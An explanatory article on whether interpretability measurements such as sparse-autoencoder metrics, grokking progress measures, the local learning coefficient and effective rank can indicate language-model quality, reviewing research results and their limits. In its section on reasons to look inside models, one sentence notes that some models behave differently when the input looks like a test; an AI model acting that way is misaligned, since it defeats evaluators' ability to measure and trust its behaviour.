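# Can the output of interpretability tools show how good a model is?

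## What an internal measurement must do to count as a diagnostic

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Most recent work concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Researchers usually start from a narrow question, such as where a model stores the fact that Paris is in France. Their tools produce numbers, such as how many distinct patterns appear in the network's internal state, how many are active at once, how much of the state remains unexplained, and how many components a behaviour needs. Hardly anyone built these tools to measure how good a model is, so using their numbers for that purpose requires evidence that the two are linked.

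An internal measurement counts as a diagnostic if someone can infer model quality from it, including for models that weren't used to tune the measurement. Model quality here means either how well a model performs or how well its training run is going, regardless of the model's scores so far. Good performance can mean low loss (prediction error) on text held out from training, high benchmark accuracy, or accuracy that holds up when the data shift. The standard way to assess model quality is behavioural evaluation, which means giving the model test inputs and scoring its outputs.

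### Activations, dictionaries, circuits and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training stops. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers can use these to repeat the same measurement at many points in a model's training.

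Activations are hard to read directly, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector h, and its decoder turns h back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

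x̂ = Dh + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of h is a feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction in activation space. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries. Standard training minimises the average of

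‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Some later designs drop the second term. For example, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a "TopK" SAE, which keeps the k largest entries of h and sets the rest to zero.

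L0, the usual measure of sparsity, is the average number of non-zero entries in h per token. In a TopK SAE the researcher chooses it in advance, so it cannot reveal anything about the model. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures reconstruction:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation vector. A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0, and one that does no better than guessing the average every time has an FVU of 1. Many papers report explained variance instead, which is 1 minus FVU.

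Loss recovered measures whether the reconstruction keeps what the model needs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, splice x̂ into the running model in place of x, measure the model's loss, and compare it with the loss when zeros replace x:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

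Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with a layer zeroed is 11.0 and the loss with the SAE is 3.2. Loss recovered is then 97.5%. Zeroing a whole layer damages a model so badly that almost any replacement scores well by comparison. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but with it in place, GPT-4's loss was that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget.

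Unlike SAEs, which describe a model's representations, circuits describe its computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) or features, and the edges are the flows of information between them. Researchers usually look for the smallest subgraph that is enough, or nearly enough, to reproduce some behaviour. The circuit's size is the number of nodes or edges in that subgraph.

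A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a sentence's sentiment is positive or whether the model's answer is right. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations. A common score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

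Rank correlation is the usual statistic for checking whether an internal measurement puts models in the same order as their benchmark scores. It runs from −1 (exactly opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks. Kendall's version, when there are no ties, is the share of model pairs that the two measures order the same way minus the share they order oppositely.

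### A good tool or a good model

SAE papers report L0, FVU and loss recovered to judge the SAE. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) has become the standard test suite for this purpose. It
 scores over 200 SAEs of seven designs, which the team trained on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, on eight metrics. For the auto-interpretability score, a language model writes a description of a feature from examples, then uses the description to predict which new passages activate it. Other metrics test whether a single feature matches a known concept, or whether deleting a few features removes one concept without affecting related ones. Such comparisons vary the SAE while keeping the model it was trained on fixed, so a diagnostic of models would need a different design that applies one SAE recipe to many models.

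However, the recipe's effect on the score depends on the model. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed k of 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error. With a dictionary of fixed size, the more capable model would therefore tend to have a worse FVU. Model quality can also affect a score meant to measure the tool. On a metric involving professions and gender, one SAE design had a clear advantage on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attributed this to the smaller model's weaker representation of such concepts. This sensitivity to model quality is slightly encouraging for anyone hoping to find a diagnostic, but it is accidental and far from a usable measurement.

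These numbers may also measure the tool poorly. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. On real activations, SAEs with parts frozen at random values or held close to them came near fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on auto-interpretability and 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance.

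Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the SAEBench metrics and found that their reliability varied widely. On artificial data with known features, the accuracy of probes restricted to a few SAE features had a Spearman correlation of up to 0.87 with the SAE's true quality. Targeted probe perturbation, which deletes features and compares the damage across probes, had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting. At larger settings, its score fell as the SAE trained. We shouldn't assume that a metric that measures SAE quality poorly tracks the quality of the underlying model, though in principle it could.

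### Why look inside at all

Speed is the most practical reason to use an internal measurement. Running a full set of benchmarks on every checkpoint takes time, especially where the model must write long answers. But an internal measurement may not be faster. Barez and colleagues, who generally favour examining models' internals, describe behavioural evaluations as typically fast and inexpensive, since they need only the model's outputs and reference answers. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on a data-centre GPU, so a measurement that needs a new SAE for every checkpoint has a large disadvantage. A probe or a statistic of the weights can take far less computation.

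Accuracy can stay flat while something changes inside the model. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which attention heads that track syntax formed before the model improved on a grammar benchmark. The heads formed during a sharp drop in training loss, so someone watching the loss would also have noticed that something had changed, but not what it was.

An internal measurement can also help when labelled test data are missing. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, had in mind people who download a finished model and know little about how it was trained or on what data. For them, a number computed from the weights alone would be worth having even if it were less accurate than a benchmark. Benchmarks also have problems: test questions leak into training data, scores reach the maximum, and some models behave differently when the input looks like a test. These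 problems make an accurate internal measurement more valuable, but they aren't evidence that any particular measurement is accurate.

### Four tests

**Does the number differ between a trained model and a null model?** A null model is a comparison network that lacks the property in question, most simply one with random weights. If an SAE gives similar scores on both, the score reflects the tool or the statistics of the text. Researchers have run this comparison on random-weight transformers, whereas the frozen-SAE experiment above randomised the tool and left the model intact. The equivalent test for probes is the control task, in which the researcher retrains the probe on the same inputs with random labels. Barez and colleagues describe the gap between real and control accuracy as the probe's selectivity. A small gap suggests that the probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity.

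The difference also has to exceed the measurement's noise. Chanin scored one unchanged SAE five times with different random seeds. Targeted probe perturbation, with 50 features deleted, averaged 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 before the difference could be distinguished from noise. For the best probing metric, the average was 0.800 and the threshold was 0.008. Passing the null test is still a weak requirement, since anyone choosing between two models already knows that both have had some training.

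**Does it add information beyond loss or a simple behavioural test?** Training already produces the loss, which needs no labels beyond the text. Almost any quantity that changes as a model improves will correlate with benchmark scores, and loss may account for most of that correlation. A forecast from loss plus the internal measurement should therefore be compared with a forecast from loss alone. Some measures overlap with loss by construction. The formula for loss recovered, for example, includes the model's original loss. The behavioural test should also be as informative as possible. Exact-match accuracy can jump while the probability the model assigns to the right answer climbs smoothly, so an internal measurement may be more informative than accuracy but less informative than that probability.

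**Is the measurement still linked to quality when size and training settings are held fixed?** Model size is the most obvious confound because it affects both the internal measurement and the model's quality. As a hypothetical example, we could count the features an SAE finds in each of six models, three small and three large.

| Model | Features | Benchmark score | Rank by features | Rank by score |
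|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small A | 1,000 | 42 | 1 | 3 |
| Small B | 1,100 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Small C | 1,200 | 40 | 3 | 1 |
| Large A | 10,000 | 62 | 4 | 6 |
| Large B | 11,000 | 61 | 5 | 5 |
| Large C | 12,000 | 60 | 6 | 4 |

The squared differences between the two ranks add up to 16, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 16) ÷ (6 × 35), or 0.54. An ordinary correlation on the raw numbers is 0.98. Yet within each size the correlation is −1, so models with more features score lower. The overall correlations are positive because large models have more features and score higher than small ones, a difference in scores that we could have predicted from file size. Someone who used the feature count to choose among the three large models would pick the worst.

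Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are pooled, occurs with real networks. Martin and Mahoney examined about 150 image classifiers from a contest on predicting accuracy on unseen data. The models in each group had the same depth and differed only in their training settings. One of the measures, alpha, describes how quickly the largest eigenvalues of a layer's weights tail off. In one of the contest's two sets, alpha fell as accuracy rose within each group, but rose with accuracy when the groups were pooled.

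The remedy is to compare only models or tools that are similar on the confounding variable. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this when testing whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering, which means pushing a model's output by adding a feature's direction to its activations. Across 90 SAEs, Kendall's correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30. Among SAEs of similar L0, the average correlation dropped to 0.17, with values from 0.54 for the sparsest group to −0.22 for one of the densest. Matching leaves small groups, however. Three models will be in perfectly reversed order by chance one time in six, so even the two −1s in the table would be weak evidence of a true negative link. Following a single training run removes size as a confound but introduces time as another, because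 two quantities that both drift steadily over training will correlate even if they are unrelated.

**The measurement must work on new models or predict later checkpoints.** A researcher who tries thirty measurements on ten models will probably find one that fits by chance. To rule this out, researchers can fix the formula, including any layer choice or threshold, and apply it to models that played no part in the search. A stricter test for training runs is to use the measurement at one checkpoint to forecast a later one, as researchers do with probes trained to predict benchmark scores. Most evidence about internal change is weaker, because researchers typically work out a mechanism in the finished model and then trace its growth back through earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues report that this is true even of the local learning coefficient, which measures how flat the loss is around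 the current weights. They say researchers have matched its changes to known events only after training, and nobody has yet used it to predict a transition in advance.

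## Modular addition, where an internal measure moved before test accuracy

Some small networks learn their training examples quickly but fail on unseen examples for thousands of steps before getting nearly all of them right. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave this delayed generalisation its name in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill the gaps in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96, like hours on a clock. A network trained on half of the division table reached nearly perfect accuracy on that half in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up.

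Model quality here means test accuracy, measured on held-out pairs of numbers. During the long plateau, test accuracy stays near chance whether the network is about to generalise or never will, so a diagnostic would have to tell these two cases apart before accuracy moves. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) proposed two quantities that changed thousands of steps before test accuracy did.

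### The algorithm in the trained weights

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The input is two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign. The output is a logit (a raw score) for each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (about 3,800) and tested it on the rest. Each epoch was a single training step that used all the training pairs and applied weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

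By taking the final weights apart, the researchers found that the network adds by rotating around a circle. Its embedding, the table that turns each input number n into a vector, contains cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. The attention heads and neurons then combine a and b through two standard trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

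sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the output weights compute

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency alone hardly separates the right answer from some wrong ones. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network used five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores.

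The researchers tested this account by intervening on the network. If it is right, the network's output should depend on only ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

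### Restricted and excluded loss

Both proposed measures start from a Fourier transform of the logits. The researchers run a checkpoint on all 12,769 pairs and arrange the logits for each answer in a grid, with a row for each a and a column for each b. The transform rewrites each grid as a sum of waves, which the researchers can keep or delete one by one.

Restricted loss is the network's loss when its logits are rebuilt from only the constant term and the waves that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five key frequencies. If the network has already built part of the addition algorithm but memorised answers still outweigh its output, restricted loss will be lower than test loss.

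For excluded loss, they do the opposite. They delete the key frequencies, keep the rest, and measure the loss on the training pairs. Memorised answers should be spread across many frequencies, so deleting a few does little harm. A network that computes its training answers by trigonometry will do much worse after the deletion. Excluded loss should therefore rise as the network moves from memory to the general rule, even while its ordinary training loss stays the same.

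The two measures and the test results divided the main run into three phases:

| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Test accuracy | low | low | rises to nearly 100% |

Excluded loss started to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped. Nanda and colleagues think weight decay causes the change. Memorisation and the trigonometric solution both fit the training pairs, but the trigonometric one needs smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it. Once the circuit is complete, weight decay removes the memorised answers that were spoiling the network's output on new pairs. A run without weight decay works as a null model. The network never generalised in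 that run, and excluded loss passed the test by never rising.

Other internal measurements moved later. The weights became sharply sparser in the Fourier basis (concentrated on fewer frequencies) only during cleanup, when test loss was already dropping. *Grokking* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97, where Fourier sparsity stayed low during memorisation and climbed steeply during the transition. As a progress measure, sparsity would have given almost no warning that test performance was about to improve.

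### Measures built with hindsight

Nanda and colleagues finished training the network, worked out its algorithm, read the key frequencies off the final weights, and only then computed the two losses at earlier checkpoints. At epoch 1,400, nobody could have known which five frequencies to keep. Four more runs, identical except for the random seed, also learned the trigonometric algorithm, but each used only three or four key frequencies, which differed between runs.

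In a footnote, the researchers suggest a partial remedy, which is to compute excluded loss separately for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and take the largest value. They report that the resulting curves look broadly similar. This version doesn't require the run's final weights, so it could be used to monitor a new network on the same task from the start of training. But it still requires knowing that such networks add by trigonometry. The researchers learned this by studying a fully trained network, which wouldn't be possible for a capability that no model has yet acquired.

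Even with the right frequencies, the measures don't show when the transition will happen. Memorisation ended at around epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but the later phases came at different times. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general threshold for predicting the transition. A usable warning would also have to avoid false alarms on runs that never generalise, such as the networks they trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs, which hadn't grokked after 40,000 epochs.

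The idea of measuring progress while accuracy stays flat came from Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They studied sparse parity, a task in which a network must determine whether a few positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of ones, without being told which positions matter. They proved that training gradually amplifies a mechanism for solving the task, and used this theory to develop a progress measure based on how far the weights had moved from their starting values. Because the measure came from a theory of training, they didn't have to analyse the internals of a trained network, but they needed a task simple enough to analyse mathematically.

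### Later tests of progress measures

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Progress Measures* that researchers had not explained why progress measures work. A measure may capture some property of networks with small weights, but nobody had proved that weight decay must produce that property, or that the property makes the network generalise. In their account, weight decay pushes the embeddings of the numbers towards uniform spacing, while the choice of training pairs limits how high test accuracy can go. Uniform spacing is therefore not sufficient for grokking, and a measure of it could look good in a run that will never reach full test accuracy.

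They propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers:

MED = (1/p) × the sum over i of ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖

where φ(i) is the embedding of the number i, p is the modulus and the last number's neighbour is 0. They report that MED and test loss change almost identically. That makes it a possible substitute for test loss where held-out data are missing, but not an early warning. MED also falls whenever all the embeddings shrink together, which weight decay can cause without any change in their arrangement. Gu and colleagues' criticism is sound, but a warning can be useful before anyone understands why it works, provided that it works on new runs.

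Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, checked for advance warning directly. Their task was parity matching, in which a network sees two numbers from 0 to 47 and must say whether they are both even or both odd. The right answers form a checkerboard on a 48-by-48 grid, so the researchers didn't need to reverse-engineer anything to know what the general rule looks like. They took the grid of logits L, subtracted its mean, and measured how much of the checkerboard it contained:

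strength = the sum over i and j of (L[i, j] − mean) × (−1)^(i + j) ÷ 48

Their restricted loss, measured on test pairs, keeps only the mean and the checkerboard part of the logits. Their excluded loss, measured on training pairs, removes the checkerboard part. They also tried two measures in the style of Barak and colleagues: how far the weights had moved from their starting values, and how much of the last hidden layer's activity followed the checkerboard.

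None of these measures gave a useful warning in the four runs they examined. Restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau, which lasted at least 5,000 epochs, and began to fall only about 50 epochs before held-out loss did. They recorded results every 25 epochs at that stage, so the lead was about two readings. Excluded loss kept falling until close to the transition, then rose. The weights moved mostly early on and then stayed at about the same distance, and the checkerboard signal in the hidden layer appeared only as the network generalised.

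The test covered only four runs, all clear cases of grokking. Only 177 of the 1,000 runs in the original pool reached 95% test accuracy, so the test can't show whether the measures would have given false alarms on the runs that didn't. It also doesn't overturn the result on modular addition, because the two tasks differ in a way that may matter. In modular addition, the overall size of the weights falls before the network generalises, but in parity matching it hardly changed until held-out loss began to improve. The test does show that grokking doesn't always come with a long lead, even when researchers know the exact form of the right answer in advance.

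Lin and Wang did detect an earlier change by another method. They briefly raised or lowered weight decay at many points along the plateau and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. Starting roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, bigger changes in weight decay consistently produced bigger shifts in timing. However, they had to train each altered copy until it generalised, and one example run needed 3,310 copies. The method therefore helps explain how grokking happens, but it can't forecast a run still in progress.

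Other researchers have looked for measures that don't depend on the learned algorithm. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes work on modular arithmetic in which the curvature of the loss perpendicular to the training path rose sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before the model generalised. A simpler measure is the overall size of the weights. *ILDR* (2026) reports that it usually shifts at or after the transition, but in Nanda and colleagues' main run the sum of squared weights was already falling during circuit formation.

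### Scoring the measures as forecasts

Once a training run is over, it is easy to spot a curve that bent before accuracy rose. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used a harder standard. Howe fixed the alarm rule in advance, then counted how many steps of warning it gave and how many false alarms it raised on runs where the capability never appeared. The test covered 466 grokking runs, some on modular arithmetic and some on recognising handwritten digits.

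On the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before generalisation. It failed when Howe altered training so that the size of the weights no longer tracked progress. In the algorithmic runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5%. Some networks developed the internal structure that normally goes with generalisation but never generalised. They showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before they generalised. This is a serious problem for measures like restricted loss, which detect part of a mechanism but can't show that the rest will follow.

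Howe had more success predicting when small language models trained on an artificial language would learn induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on an attention head that attends to the previous token, and this head forms first. Across 30 runs with different random seeds, when the head formed predicted when induction would appear, with a Spearman correlation of 0.977 and a median warning of 975 steps. A rule based on training loss, with its threshold tuned for best performance, ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then applied the head-based rule, without changing it, to 20 new runs in two new settings, and its predicted interval contained the true time in 19 of them.

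The rule failed in a language where looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons. There it gave a false alarm in all ten runs that Howe had designed to prevent induction from developing. Also requiring an early behavioural sign of copying removed the false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. The forecast worked best when it combined an internal measurement with a behavioural one. Howe could design it only because earlier research had worked out how induction heads form.

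### Would held-out loss have given the same warning?

In Nanda and colleagues' main run, test loss stayed flat throughout circuit formation because the memorised answers kept it high. It dropped only at about epoch 9,400, shortly before test accuracy rose, whereas excluded loss had been climbing since about epoch 1,400.

The run by Power and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Held-out loss rose for most of the plateau, from about step 100 to about step 100,000, and started to fall at roughly the point where held-out accuracy first began to improve. Someone watching the loss would have learned that the long climb to full accuracy was beginning, but not much earlier than someone watching accuracy. In parity matching, by contrast, held-out loss gave nearly the same warning as restricted loss, and computing it required no knowledge of the rule.

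Restricted and excluded loss had a real advantage on modular addition, but they are unusual internal measures because they use only the logits, which are the model's outputs. Interpretability showed which patterns in the outputs to keep or delete. Anyone who knows those patterns can calculate both losses without looking inside the network, so it is fair to conclude that an informed analysis of outputs beat plain held-out loss. Simpler breakdowns of the outputs can help too. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add five-digit numbers, one of its sudden improvements was invisible in the average loss but clear in the loss for a single digit of the answer.

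The conditions that made held-out loss uninformative are also rare. Nanda and colleagues found no delay in generalisation when they trained networks on 60% or more of the pairs, or when they trained on 30% with a modulus of 401, which provides far more data. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that, outside algorithmic tasks, researchers have produced grokking only by starting training with weights much larger than usual. When every training example is new, a network can't lower its training loss by memorising, so training loss and held-out loss move together. Both can still fall abruptly, as Nanda and colleagues saw when induction heads formed in a network trained to predict repeated sequences, with new data at every step.

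## Stages of language-model pretraining seen from inside

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Most of this text is new to the model, so held-out loss usually falls without the long plateau seen in grokking. But the loss is an average over many abilities, so one ability can appear suddenly while the average barely moves. Researchers have looked for such changes by tracking internal measurements across many checkpoints and finding the turning points. Two such measurements are the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes the loss around the current weights, and the effective rank, which counts the directions that the activations use. Model quality here means both what a checkpoint can do and whether the run is going well.

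### The local learning coefficient

A network can usually change in many small ways without getting worse, and the LLC measures how much room it has to do so. Let w* be a solution, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the loss at w*. As ε gets very small, the volume shrinks roughly as a power of ε:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC and c is a constant. Each time ε halves, the volume shrinks by a factor of 2^λ, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the exact formula.

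Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The weights with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so halving ε halves the area, and the LLC is 1. If the loss is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, the area is proportional to √ε, so halving ε leaves 71% of the area, and the LLC is 1/2. In sums like these, each squared weight adds 1/2, each weight to the fourth power adds 1/4, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. A higher LLC therefore means, roughly, that the model depends on more of its weights, and researchers often treat it as a measure of complexity. Both w² and 100w² add 1/2, because the factor of 100 makes the loss steeper and the low-loss region smaller but doesn't change the power of ε that the region's size is proportional to.

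Nobody can compute this volume directly for millions of weights, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint, they take many small, noisy training steps while a penalty pulls the weights back towards the start. They then compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the checkpoint:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

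Here n is the number of data points, and β sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. If many changes to the weights are harmless, the sampler can move around without raising the loss much, and the estimate is low. The theory assumes that w* is a local minimum, which a checkpoint in the middle of training usually isn't. Partly for this reason, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) treats the order of the estimates as more reliable than their exact values.

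The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that also suggests why training might proceed in stages. In Bayesian learning, the solution that wins after n examples is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and a local learning coefficient (LLC) of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. Bayesian learning favors the first, simpler solution until the number of training examples reaches about 20,000, then switches abruptly to the second, more accurate one. Transformers are trained by gradient descent instead, so this is an analogy and not a prediction about them.

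### What appeared at the turning points

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) through the training of two small models. The first was a language model with two attention layers and 3.4 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. They smoothed the LLC curve, divided training into stages at the points where the curve levelled off, and looked for changes in the model during each stage.

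| Stage | Steps | What the model learned or built |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicting the next token from the current one alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common three- and four-token sequences; use of a token's position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, and with them better use of earlier text |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

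The LLC fell during LM3, as the previous-token heads were forming. In the theory's standard transitions, a lower loss comes with a higher LLC. Hoogland and colleagues do not have a full explanation for the drop in LLC.

The second model, with about 52,000 parameters, learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. In each sequence, y was a weighted sum of the four entries of x plus noise, and the weights were different every time. In the first 1,000 steps the model learned to predict values close to zero, the best guess without using the examples. By step 40,000 it had learned to use them. The LLC then fell sharply over two stages, until step 320,000. Meanwhile, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many of the weights in its normalisation layers shrank to zero. Reading the drop in the LLC as a sign of a simpler and hence better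 model would therefore have missed the loss of robustness.

These stages were fairly reproducible. In all five runs with different random seeds, the language model went through LM1 to LM4, although in three of the runs LM5 split into further stages. The regression model had the same five stages in every run. The LLC also revealed more boundaries than standard measures of curvature, which showed only one of the regression model's four. However, the boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for calling the curve flat.

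A one-layer language model serves as a partial control because it can't form the induction circuit. Its local learning coefficient (LLC) still dropped between steps 400 and 900, shortly before a bump in the loss, so a drop in the LLC doesn't prove that an induction circuit is forming. The one-layer and two-layer models both learned to use position at step 900, but this was the second stage boundary for the one-layer model and the first for the two-layer model. The number of boundaries a model has passed therefore doesn't show how far it has developed.

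Much of this development is also visible in a model's outputs. Hoogland and colleagues identified the early stages by comparing the model's predictions with the frequencies of short token sequences. They tracked in-context learning by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a passage from the loss at the 500th. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes a similar progression using only the probabilities that models assign. The models' predictions first follow the overall frequency of each word, then increasingly follow five-word sequences.

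These output tests also take much less computation than estimating the LLC. For the main language model, the estimate took about 200 hours on a data-centre GPU, while training took 6. With fewer samples, estimation for the extra runs took about 2 hours on Google's TPU chips, still longer than the 1.5 hours of training.

Researchers can compute the LLC without knowing what the model is about to learn, which is an advantage over these output tests and the progress measures for grokking. The LLC shows them when to look for a change, but they still have to find out what changed, and they may not succeed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of model, still lists the main changes in LM5 as undetermined.

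Wang, Hoogland and colleagues measured the LLC separately for each attention head by letting only that head's weights vary. Heads with similar jobs had similar curves over training. In the second layer, heads with a high final LLC tended to have memorised many token sequences, while those with a low one followed simple rules, such as matching brackets or continuing a repeated sequence. Two induction heads ended with almost the same LLC on general text, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code. When the researchers disabled each head in turn, the one with the higher LLC on code mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters. The LLC helped show what each head does, but it doesn't rank the heads by quality, since a model may need both simple rules and memorised phrases.

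### Effective rank and spectral decay

The effective rank takes much less work to compute. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, ran 15,000 passages through each checkpoint and collected the last layer's activation at the final token of each passage. They then computed the covariance matrix of these vectors, whose singular values give the variance along each of its main axes. Dividing each singular value by their total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The effective rank, also known as RankMe, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

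RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four axes each account for 0.25 of the variance, the entropy is ln 4 and RankMe is exactly 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.168 and RankMe is about 1.18. The activations still vary along four axes, but nearly all the variance lies along one. The singular values of the centred activation matrix are proportional to the square roots of these variances, and using them instead would give a RankMe of about 2.2 in the second case, so effective ranks are comparable only if researchers computed them in the same way.

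The second measure, alpha-ReQ, describes how quickly the variance falls from one axis to the next. Li and colleagues found that it roughly follows a power law, in which the variance along the i-th axis is proportional to

i^(−α)

With α = 1, the tenth axis has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. A larger alpha-ReQ therefore means more concentrated activations and usually a lower RankMe. Unlike RankMe, alpha-ReQ doesn't depend on the length of the activation vectors.

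### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues applied both measures to OLMo-2 and Pythia, two families of open models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. The models had between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. In all of them, the effective rank fell, rose and then fell again.

The activations first collapsed onto a few directions while the learning rate was still rising to its full value. Early checkpoints produced repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt.

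The rank then grew two- to threefold. To find out what the models were learning, Li and colleagues compared the probabilities Pythia models assigned to answers against those of a simple lookup model, which finds the longest matching phrase in the training data and predicts what followed it. Agreement rose as the rank grew and peaked near the end of that growth. Nearly 90% of the matches were five tokens or shorter, so the comparison mostly measured memory for short phrases.

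In the last phase, the rank fell and alpha-ReQ rose. Agreement with the lookup model levelled off or dropped slightly, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose steeply. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both expansion and compression.

The loss fell almost continuously while the effective rank fell, rose and fell again, so a single rank value can't show whether a model is good or bad. The same value can occur three times in one run. A hypothetical reading of 150 could come from a model that is still producing repetitive text, one that is learning short phrases, or one that is getting better at factual questions. Knowing that the rank is falling isn't enough either, because it falls in both the first phase and the last. The number of phases also isn't fixed, since OLMo-2 7B showed signs of another expansion and compression late in its training.

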